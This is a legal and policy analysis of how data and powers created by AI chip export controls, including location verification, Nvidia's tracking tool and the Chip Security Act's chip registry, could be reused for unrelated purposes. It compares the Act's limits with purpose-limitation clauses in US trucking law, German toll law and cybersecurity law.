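# Legal and treaty limits on reusing data and powers from AI chip governance

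## What chip governance records, and what it lets governments do

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Data centres install them by the thousand, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has been tightening the rules on exporting these chips. Its main aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting enough of them to build the most capable models. Chip governance loosely refers to these controls and the methods of checking that they work.

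Checking chips produces records of where each chip is, what condition it is in, who owns it and who rents time on it. Enforcement also requires powers, such as the power to refuse a licence. A government could use these records or powers for purposes unrelated to keeping chips from restricted buyers, such as spying, trade bargaining or policing. Lawyers call this secondary use when it involves data, and the term can also cover powers. Legislators and treaty drafters have tried to limit secondary use with measures such as lists of permitted uses, confidentiality clauses and deletion deadlines. How strict these limits need to be depends on what the records contain.

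A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can have them smuggled in, typically through a buyer in a third country, or rent chips abroad over the internet. Renting was legal for a long time. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Knowing where a chip is helps a government against smuggling but not against renting, for which it has to know who the customers are.

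### What each method yields

Location verification means checking where a chip is, and one version relies on timing. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, reports that it holds a certain chip, and a trusted server in Singapore, about 30 kilometres away, checks the report.

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer placed in its hardware, and sends the signature back.
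3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip. A correct signature shows that the reply came from a holder of the key. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a distance. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is slower, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which brings the working limit down to 100 × *t*.

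If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres of Singapore whatever the connection, and within 300 if the signal went by fibre. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, or 20 through fibre, so the chip is not on Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

The chip could still be in Singapore, or across the strait in Indonesia. A signal takes 0.3 milliseconds to travel 30 kilometres of fibre and back. Routers, indirect cable routes and the signing itself take up the rest of the measured time, and the server cannot separate these delays from distance. Every millisecond of such delay adds 100 to 150 kilometres of uncertainty. It can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. More servers in other cities narrow the area. With good servers close by, the method can reasonably be expected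 to be accurate to within tens to a few hundred kilometres, but with distant ones it is much less accurate. The method also fails if somebody extracts the secret key and uses it on an ordinary computer in Johor. A missing reply proves little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or may be switched off.

Chip telemetry is data that a chip or its server reports about itself, such as identity, temperature, faults and power draw. Operators already collect it to find failing hardware. Over weeks, it also reveals how the chips are being used. Power draw tracks how busy the machines are, so thousands of chips at near-constant full load for a month suggest a large training run.

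A site audit is cruder than a timed signal, but it can establish which building a chip is in, which no timed signal can. The inspector reads serial numbers off the racks, which confirms the chips' location only for that day, and also sees the cooling, the layout and whatever else is in the hall. Company attestations are signed statements about where chips are and who uses them. They cost almost nothing, but their reliability depends on the signer's honesty and fear of penalties.

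Customer identity records are the most revealing kind. For example, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January requires licence applicants to list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, as well as users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The recipient of the chips must also screen its customers, as banks do. These requirements produce a list of companies and the corporate groups they belong to.

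### Practice at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a software tool it introduced in 2025. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it now covers over 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

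According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia pitched the Fleet Intelligence tool in May as a service that shows customers their chips around the world on one screen, monitors the health of the machines, and checks cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. Operators had their own reasons to want these functions. The same data now also serves as evidence for a regulator, which is a modest case of secondary use, though Nvidia has announced it openly.

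The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress, where lawmakers wanted answers about advanced chips reaching China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that Bloomberg sees it as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia itself set the requirement as a condition for its customers, so a statute that restricts what BIS may do with its files does not by itself restrict what Nvidia may do with its own.

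Nvidia is also setting up a global intelligence and national security team under a new vice president who reports to Huang. Nvidia says the team's members have deep experience from earlier government posts and will engage with people in the intelligence and national security community. Martin adds that the team will assess the national security risk of products, services and customers. These contacts give Nvidia, which runs the tracking tool, a standing channel to agencies that would find the tool's data useful, but they are not evidence that it shares location records.

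The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 19 November, closes much of the rental route. (Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI.) Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that sells a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered needs a licence at that point.

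Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that share work over a network. An operator has to keep a running record of how much computing each customer gets and who ultimately owns that customer to know whether it is above the threshold.

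Two exemptions in the rule come with reporting duties. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips files reports. The second exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that this exemption covers only computing that serves such systems exclusively, and that it also requires reporting. Proving exclusivity would presumably take some record of what the tenant's software does, which would reveal much more than location and identity. The details may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January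 2027.

### Data and powers

What a government knows about chips is distinct from what it can do about them. The four powers that matter most in this field are to compel a company to hand over information, to refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, to require that chips have a certain feature, and to disable a chip remotely. BIS has the first two. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, concerns the third. Nvidia opposes the fourth. It wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025), and argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in.

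Somebody can copy data and use it for a new purpose without disrupting its original use, and the company concerned may never find out. When an agency uses its power to refuse a licence for a new purpose, the target knows about the refusal at once but may not know the real reason, because the agency can cite security while refusing for a trade reason.

The remote access rule shows how close the two purposes can be. In it, BIS announces that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider measures against them, beginning with import restrictions, which are a tool of trade policy. A record showing that chips leaked out of one Malaysian warehouse could thus become grounds for action against Malaysian exports in general, and under the rule this would count as enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to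 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so it was not purely the export control agency's work. Their role shows that both take an interest, but writing the rule does not entitle the Treasury to read the reports that companies file under it.

China's government has treated tracking and disabling as one threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described the technology for tracking and remotely shutting down Nvidia's chips as already mature. Nvidia issued its August statement within days.

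The complaint is limited evidence of buyers' fears, because the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor and Beijing had a clear industrial motive for steering its companies towards Chinese chips. Still, it came when location verification was only a proposal, and it was about what such a channel could do besides catch smugglers. Sellers with customers in the region can sound more relaxed. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He worries more about delay, and about rules that end up "vilifying an entire region". Unlike the Chinese state, his customers have few other suppliers to choose from, so their consent is weak evidence that they trust the arrangement.

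### One data centre, three requests

A hypothetical data centre in Johor has 100,000 H100-class chips, which is Nvidia's rounded figure for the number Fleet Intelligence covered worldwide in November 2026. A Malaysian company owns it, so the exemption for American firms does not apply. Its tenants include a bank, a university, several start-ups and a Chinese online retailer. If the retailer rents as few as 760 chips, less than one per cent of the total, it crosses the licence threshold unless it runs only recommender systems. Between them, the operator, Nvidia and BIS hold records of location checks, telemetry and a list of tenants and their owners. An American intelligence agency, an American trade negotiator and the Malaysian tax authority would all like to see these records.

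The intelligence agency gains little from the location, because a site of this size draws well over 100 megawatts and a state can find it with national technical means (its own satellites and other intelligence tools). The tenant list is more useful because it shows which companies, and perhaps which foreign ministries, keep their computing in that building. Telemetry also shows when a tenant began a large training run, and possibly which software versions the machines run, which would help anyone planning to break into them.

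The negotiator needs only the totals, which show how far Malaysia's data-centre business depends on American chips, how much of its income comes from Chinese customers, and how many licence applications are pending. A negotiator who knows that a 100,000-chip expansion is awaiting approval also knows how much a delay would hurt the other side. Any sign of missing chips gives the negotiator more leverage, given the threat of import restrictions.

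Telemetry is surprisingly useful to a tax authority for estimating income. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, the fully let site would bring in about $1.75 billion a year. If the chips were busy 80 per cent of the time but the operator declared income for only 50 per cent, an auditor would have reason to investigate. Timed location checks are nearly useless for tax purposes because they cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore, which have different tax laws. A site audit establishes which of the two the chips are in.

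Suppose BIS holds the whole file, and the law contains only a disclosure limit, a rule about whom the holder may reveal data to. If that limit bars release outside the agency, all three requests fail. But BIS also runs investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which can end in tariffs on national security grounds. A disclosure limit alone would not stop an official from taking the file from licensing work and using it in a tariff investigation, because the data would stay inside the agency.

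A use limit restricts what the holder may do with the data. A limit such as "for export enforcement only" would stop BIS from using the data in tariff work, but it would not necessarily stop BIS from sharing it. BIS could pass the tenant list to an intelligence agency for help in tracing smugglers, since that is export enforcement. Compliance with the limit would then also depend on what the agency does with its own copy.

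A collection limit restricts what data anyone may gather. If the operator had reported only that no restricted customer exceeded the threshold, the file would contain no names for any of the three to extract. But BIS could not check the report. Two small tenants may have the same Chinese parent, and only names and ownership records would show that.

An agency can also easily lift collection limits that rest on its own policy. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), another rule from the same month, sets out the powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind US controls on AI chips. Those powers include "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that other law does not prohibit, and BIS can change its rules without asking for comments first. BIS had left cloud customers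 outside its export rules since 2009, and the rule that brought many of them in took effect the day it was published.

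## What the Chip Security Act says about the data it would collect

BIS built its current chip records under its own regulations. With the Chip Security Act, Congress would add a power to record where exported AI chips are and who has them. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's companion bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), is dated 8 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to advance a revised version, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

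The newest full text available is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga filed on 28 June for the House version of the defence bill. It seems not to have advanced in that form. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments scheduled for the floor, includes only one from Huizenga, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The list skips one number, so this is good evidence but not proof. The House passed the bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

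The bill fared better in the Senate. The news item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in mid-July that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. China's embassy in Washington objected to all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. The June text is therefore the best available guide to the coming law, but much in it depends on single words that the negotiators may have changed.

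### The powers

Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce has a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The broad definition of a mechanism includes on-site audits, signed attestations, timed signals to a trusted server, and anything else the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

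A government could run such a scheme on very little data. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. A data centre whose checks all succeeded would then have nothing to report, and BIS would learn hardly anything about it.

The paragraph on enforcement goes much further. In it, the Secretary may:

- verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that has gone abroad, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate";
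- keep a record of covered chips, including the location and current end-user of each;
- require people in the supply chain to provide the information needed to maintain that record.

The record is a chip registry that would include chips under no suspicion. The Secretary "may" build it but doesn't have to. The text sets no waiting period for these powers, so the Secretary could start almost at once, while proposed rules for public comment aren't due until 270 days after enactment. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the proposed rules would be due on 27 September 2027, when the registry could already be almost nine months old. A company might argue that the powers exist only for "carrying out this subsection", and that there is little to carry out before the rules exist. That argument is reasonable, but it's hard to say whether it would win.

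The duty to provide information applies to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips. It plainly covers Nvidia, the firm that assembles the servers, the reseller and the security contractor at the data centre. It is less clear whether it covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates Nvidia's chips. Another clause exempts companies that only fabricate chips from the "mechanism requirements", but a demand for information is arguably not one of those requirements. Anyone who refuses is treated as having violated ECRA, which carries criminal penalties for wilful violations.

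The bill does not define "end-user". In existing export rules, the term means, roughly, the person abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. For rented chips, that would most naturally be the data-centre operator, so the registry would name the operator but not its tenants. But the bill uses "such as" to introduce its examples of the information companies must provide, so the list is not exhaustive. A Secretary who wanted tenant names could argue that they are needed to determine who really uses a chip.

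### The protections

The bill's most direct privacy provision says the Secretary "shall prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but only when assessing and developing enhanced mechanisms, which are improvements the Secretary may order after a study due two years after enactment. It does not cover the registry or the first mechanisms, which would already be running by then. Even for the enhancements, "prioritize" sets no standard that an official could clearly fail to meet.

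The Act makes slightly more allowance for foreign law. The proposed rules must explain how the scheme can work in countries with data privacy laws or data localisation laws (laws that require certain data to stay in the country), with "flexibility" where those laws call for it. For example, a server in the country could perhaps do the timing check and send Washington only a pass or fail result. However, the requirement applies to the proposed rules, and the final rule might allow less flexibility. The clause does not help countries that have no such laws.

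The most substantial protection in the June text is that it applies section 1761(h) of ECRA, the confidentiality clause for export licensing, to the new scheme. That clause covers information obtained under ECRA, and the chip security provisions would be outside that act. Without the extension, a company that wanted to keep its registry entry from the public might have had to argue that the entry was also an ECRA record. But section 1761(h) mainly limits disclosure. It keeps company filings from the public unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest.

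The same sentence also applies section 1762, which favors the government over the companies. That section exempts export control decisions from the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, so a company that thought the Secretary had misread the bill would find it harder to challenge that reading in court.

### Use, deletion and sharing

The June text does not list permitted uses of the data. The closest it comes is the phrase "in carrying out this subsection", which ties the Secretary's use of these powers to chip security. That phrase applies to the reason for collecting information, but no comparable phrase restricts what the Secretary may do with the information once it is in the registry. A single sentence could have done so, for example by allowing officials to consult the registry only to find diverted chips and prosecute the people responsible.

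The bill itself creates an obvious second use for the data, because it requires the Secretary of Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. A registry showing which foreign customers hold which American chips, and where, would help greatly with that assessment. Nothing in the text forbids officials from using enforcement data for this kind of market research. The research might be harmless, but the same gap would also leave the registry open to the officials who prepare tariffs, because the bill gives it to the Secretary, whose department handles both enforcement and tariffs, and not to BIS alone.

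The bill also sets no date for deleting the data. The registry has to show each chip's current end-user, but the bill does not require officials to erase the earlier entries. They would have a good reason to keep them, since an investigator who finds a smuggled chip in Shenzhen wants to know everyone who held it on the way there. A sensible retention rule would have to leave time for that kind of tracing, but the bill could still have set a limit in years.

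The Chip Security Act seems to assume that the data will be shared onward. The Secretary must ask the public how information "should be securely shared between entities", which invites advice on encryption and access controls, and perhaps on who should receive the data. This requirement does not bar any agency or foreign government from receiving it. BIS could write limits into the rules, but it could also remove them later.

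A savings clause makes it harder to read such limits into the Act. Suppose another federal agency wants a company's registry entry for an unrelated investigation. The company's lawyers might argue that Congress created a special scheme for this data, with its own confidentiality rule, and so meant to displace agencies' general powers to demand records. Courts do sometimes read a specific law as displacing a general one. But the June text says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority, whether the Secretary's own or another agency's, under ECRA or any other law.

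The bill's savings clause is oddly worded. Such clauses usually provide that nothing in the act *limits* other powers, but this one provides only that nothing in the act *directs the Secretary to limit* them. A court would probably treat it as an ordinary savings clause anyway. The clause also covers only "enforcement" authority, which does not include spying. That offers little reassurance about intelligence agencies, because the bill does not restrict their powers.

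### Why "direct" is weaker than "forbid"

The savings clause is one of six items that follow the same opening words: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". The first item covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.

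The clause means that the act cannot be read as requiring the Secretary to demand a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from demanding one. Whether the Secretary may do so depends on the Secretary's other powers.

At least two legal authorities could be used to require a kill switch. The catch-all authority in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) could support one as a condition of a licence. Under the Chip Security Act itself, the Secretary of Commerce may require enhanced mechanisms after a study that must cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A remote shutdown is one way to prevent unauthorised use.

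There is a reasonable argument that the bill would not let the Secretary require a kill switch. All the bill's examples of a chip security mechanism are ways of showing where a chip is or who controls it, and a kill switch shows neither, so it may not count as a mechanism. Congress's evident distaste for kill switches would also carry political weight, whatever its legal effect. But the definition introduces its examples with "including", which normally means that other things can qualify, and a drafter who wanted a ban could easily have written "The Secretary may not require".

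The other items in the list have the same weakness. Congress does not direct the Secretary to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or to apply the scheme to chips inside the United States. But these items do not forbid the Secretary from doing either, so the limits of the Secretary's power must be found elsewhere.

### What changed since May 2025

The bill that Huizenga introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, was blunter and less than half as long.

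| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What they must do | Implement location verification | Enable checks for illegal diversion |
| Who must supply registry data | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Almost anyone in the supply chain, including those who guard the chips |
| Aims of later mechanisms | Include any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considers appropriate | Six listed aims, including detecting diversion and US technology leadership |
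| Confidentiality | A priority for later mechanisms only | The same, with cybersecurity added, plus ECRA's confidentiality clause |
| Kill switches | No mention by name, but a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Nothing "directs" the Secretary to require them |
| Savings clause | None | Included |

Some of these changes improve privacy. The old bill would have had the Secretary look for further mechanisms to serve any foreign policy objective, which comes close to writing secondary use into the law. It also called for a study of "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing. Such checks would have been far more intrusive than finding out where the chip is. The June text omits both provisions, although the Secretary can still study other methods of preventing unauthorised use.

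The duty to verify also softened in stages. An August 2025 amendment already allowed a year and called for a mechanism that "permits" location verification (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee version as calling for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, verification only had to be consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress.

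Over a year of negotiation, the bill came to require less of the chips and more of the companies around them. The power to keep a registry stayed almost the same, but the duty to report to it expanded from licence holders to nearly the whole supply chain. These changes would ease engineers' worries about backdoors but give data-centre customers more cause for concern about the registry's records.

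### The argument over privacy

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on that scale and that location verification would close the gap. This is a strong argument for collecting location data, but it has no bearing on whether the government should be free to use the data for something else.

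Supporters' claim that the bill preserves privacy largely holds for the mechanisms. A timed signal gives only a rough location and does not reveal what the chip is computing. The bill does not order changes to hardware, and companies can be allowed to use audits or attestations instead. The claim fails for the registry, because a rough location does not protect a customer whose name and address are recorded with it. The only firm protection for registry data is against release to the public, and the public is not the most likely source of misuse.

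Industry has opposed the bill. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, lengthened the deadlines. The objection that tracking cannot be done now looks weak. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, that the requirements were technically feasible.

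The bill's text gives more support to objections about security. Nvidia warned of new vulnerabilities, but the bill requires a study of them only for the enhanced mechanisms. For the first mechanisms, the Secretary must consult security experts, which is useful, but need not take their advice. The registry would also be a target, because a thief who copied it would have a list of the sites that hold America's most advanced exported chips. The bill sets no security standard for how the Commerce Department stores it.

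The choice of mechanism also involves a trade-off between privacy and enforcement. Rehman objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which give a smuggler time to move things before the inspector arrives, and would prefer random or short-notice ones. Those would be better for catching smugglers, but inspectors would also enter data halls before operators could put confidential material out of sight. That makes it more important to settle what inspectors may do with what they see.

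A use limit should have exceptions for cases where a strict one would do harm. If a BIS official working in the registry came across signs of a planned attack, for example, few people would want the law to stop them from calling the FBI. A supporter of the Act could fairly raise such cases against a strict limit, but they don't justify leaving the limit out.

### The Johor data centre under the June text

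Under the bill, how much a company has to reveal would depend partly on where its headquarters are. The hypothetical Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor has 100,000 chips of the kind the bill covers. If its owner were American, it could offer the Secretary periodic signed statements that every chip is accounted for. The Malaysian owner could do so only if the Secretary determined that it was reliable, and would otherwise have to accept audits, timed signals or some other check. Timed signals from Singapore would be enough, because the check only has to rule out destinations of concern.

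The Act would still partly cover chips exported before it became law. The power to verify covers any chip that "has been exported", but the duty to provide information applies to chips "being exported". An owner might therefore refuse to fill in the registry forms for its older chips, at least until BIS demanded the same facts under ECRA.

The registry could then hold up to 100,000 entries for the site, each with a location in Johor and, most likely, the operator as end-user. An American intelligence agency would still need the tenants' names, which BIS may already have from licence applications and from checks under the November rule on remote access. The June text does not link the registry to those names or keep the two separate, so an official could match them and pass on the result without breaching the bill.

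The trade negotiator would benefit even more. The Commerce Department could quickly find Malaysia's total by filtering the registry by country. If the negotiator works for the US Trade Representative, a separate office, Commerce would have to share the figure, and nothing in the text prevents that. The bill also lets the Secretary set different mechanisms for different regions in light of "foreign policy objectives", so the negotiator could offer Malaysia lighter checks as part of a trade deal.

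The Malaysian tax authority has no right to the file held in Washington, though the bill does not bar the Secretary from sharing it. The authority could more easily go to the operator, which has to keep much of the same information to answer US officials, because a tax authority can generally demand business records from a company in its own country. A Malaysian data localisation law might make this easier still. If the Secretary were flexible and let the results of the checks stay in Malaysia, US officials would not have immediate access to them, but a tax inspector in Johor could easily obtain them.

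## Statutes that name the permitted uses of data

The June text of the Chip Security Act has no list of permitted uses for its chip registry. Writing such a list takes one sentence. Making it hold when another agency wants the data is harder, and a drafter has four things to settle:

1. What data the limit covers. A clause that protects "location records" may not protect the totals that an official works out from them.
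2. Which uses it permits. "Export enforcement" could mean prosecuting one smuggler in Johor or restricting imports from all of Malaysia.
3. Whom it binds. If the clause mentions only the Secretary, an agency that receives a copy may be free to do what it likes with it.
4. Which law prevails in a conflict. Police and intelligence agencies have general powers to obtain records, and a court needs to know whether the use limit overrides them.

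### Proposals from chip governance

The best-known proposals for governing chips rely mostly on engineering. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that governing chips does not require secret monitoring of users or back doors in the hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, examined a "fixed set" design, in which a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. A smuggler could not then combine chips bought in small lots into a supercomputer. No government office needs to receive data for the design to work.

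James Petrie and colleagues go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG, 2025). They propose sealing the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and applies agreed rules. The second processor could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examines the related problem of how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement while keeping their secrets.

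Where such designs work, they protect data better than any statute, since nobody can misuse data that never left the machine. They can't protect a registry of names and addresses, because that information is already outside the machine. These four works are mainly about engineering and verification, so drafters must look to other fields for wording that limits use.

### Closed lists for trucks and tolls

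American truck drivers must rest after a certain number of hours of driving. Electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when and where a truck moves, replaced paper logs that drivers could easily falsify. Congress required the devices in a 2012 highway law and limited how the data may be used. Under section 31137(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation may use the data "only to enforce the Secretary's motor carrier safety and related regulations". Two paragraphs later, the statute sets a narrower limit for enforcement personnel, requiring the Secretary to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that they use the data only to check compliance with the rules on hours.

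The two lists don't match. If a log shows a truck on a road closed to its hazardous cargo, the first paragraph seems to let the Secretary act on that, while the third seems to stop a roadside inspector from doing so. Many of those inspectors work for the states, and the third paragraph applies to them only through whatever measures the Secretary devises.

A federal appeals judge raised this worry in September 2016, when an association of independent truckers challenged the rule requiring the devices. According to Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?*, the Transportation Department's lawyer answered that an official policy of December 2015 expressly limits the data's use to enforcing hours-of-service rules. That policy offers some protection, but the department can withdraw it. The clause also covers only people who work in truck enforcement, so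 it does not stop a detective with a warrant, or a lawyer for someone hurt in a crash, from getting the logs.

A German court used the same kind of gap. Germany charges heavy lorries for using its motorways, and the toll system records each lorry's number plate, route and times. The original toll law allowed this data to be used only for collecting the toll and checking payment. In August 2003, before the toll had started, a court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about the theft of a container lorry that carried an automatic toll device. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the court read the limit narrowly, in light of the criminal procedure rules on telecommunications data.

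The federal data protection commissioner asked for a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence saying, roughly translated, that transfer, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is not permitted. Prosecutors could still have pointed to Germany's general data protection act, which let public bodies reuse personal data to prosecute crimes. The research service rejected that legal basis because the toll law was more specific and parliament had amended the toll law's data rules more recently. It also rejected the code of criminal procedure as a basis, because that code is plainly one of the "other legal provisions" and parliament had meant to exclude it.

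In 2005 the new sentence in the toll law stopped prosecutors from using toll data to investigate a lorry driver who had used his vehicle to kill someone. The research service thought the ban might raise a constitutional problem if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but it saw too little sign of that in this case. It suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law closer to the general act, which has exceptions.

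The interior minister wanted to go further and lift the limit. In *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union replied that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition of a strict limit. Politicians were still debating the idea in 2017 (*Mautdaten*). By contrast, a 2021 Bundestag bill dealt with using toll data as evidence in toll cases and for statistics, which are much closer to the original purpose.

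The first German limit failed because of its wording, but the revised one held up in a murder inquiry. That is good evidence for stating explicitly in a statute which law prevails. But the German clause also had support that an American one would lack, because Germany's constitutional court recognises a right of individuals to control their personal data. A company in Johor that rents out chips could not count on a similar right in an American court, so its protection would depend almost entirely on the wording of the statute.

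### Broad lists for hackers and investors

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is looser. It lets a company that spots an attack on its network share the technical details with the federal government or other companies, and protects it from lawsuits for doing so. Agencies may use the information "solely" for the purposes listed in the act, but those purposes are very broad. They include cybersecurity, averting a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, identity theft, espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

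Each of these uses is easy to defend, but the same list would let an American agency search a chip registry for a trade secrets case unrelated to smuggling. A list this broad is open-ended in practice, because an official who wants the data can usually find a listed use that fits.

The act is much firmer in barring regulators from using the shared information to regulate the lawful activities of the companies that supplied it, with a narrow exception for writing cybersecurity rules. The law firm Hunton counts limits on regulatory use among the law's main protections in *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Sharing is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains, so the government had to offer something like this or companies that feared their regulators would have withheld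 information. A chip registry would be compulsory, so the chip customers it lists would have less leverage to demand similar protection.

The act is still in force on 5 December 2026. Its original ten-year term ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept it alive with short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

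After the 2015 act expires, its rules continue to apply to information obtained under it before the expiry. A temporary chip law would need the same provision, because otherwise the government could keep the data after the limit on its use had lapsed.

The United States also restricts American investment in sensitive technology in countries such as China, and some investors have to file reports with the Treasury. Congress enacted section 4588 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Exemption from disclosure* (2025), on 18 December 2025. It mainly limits disclosure of those reports, but some of its exceptions allow disclosure only for a stated purpose. The Secretary of the Treasury may share information with another American agency, or with the government of an ally or partner, "only to the extent necessary for national security purposes".

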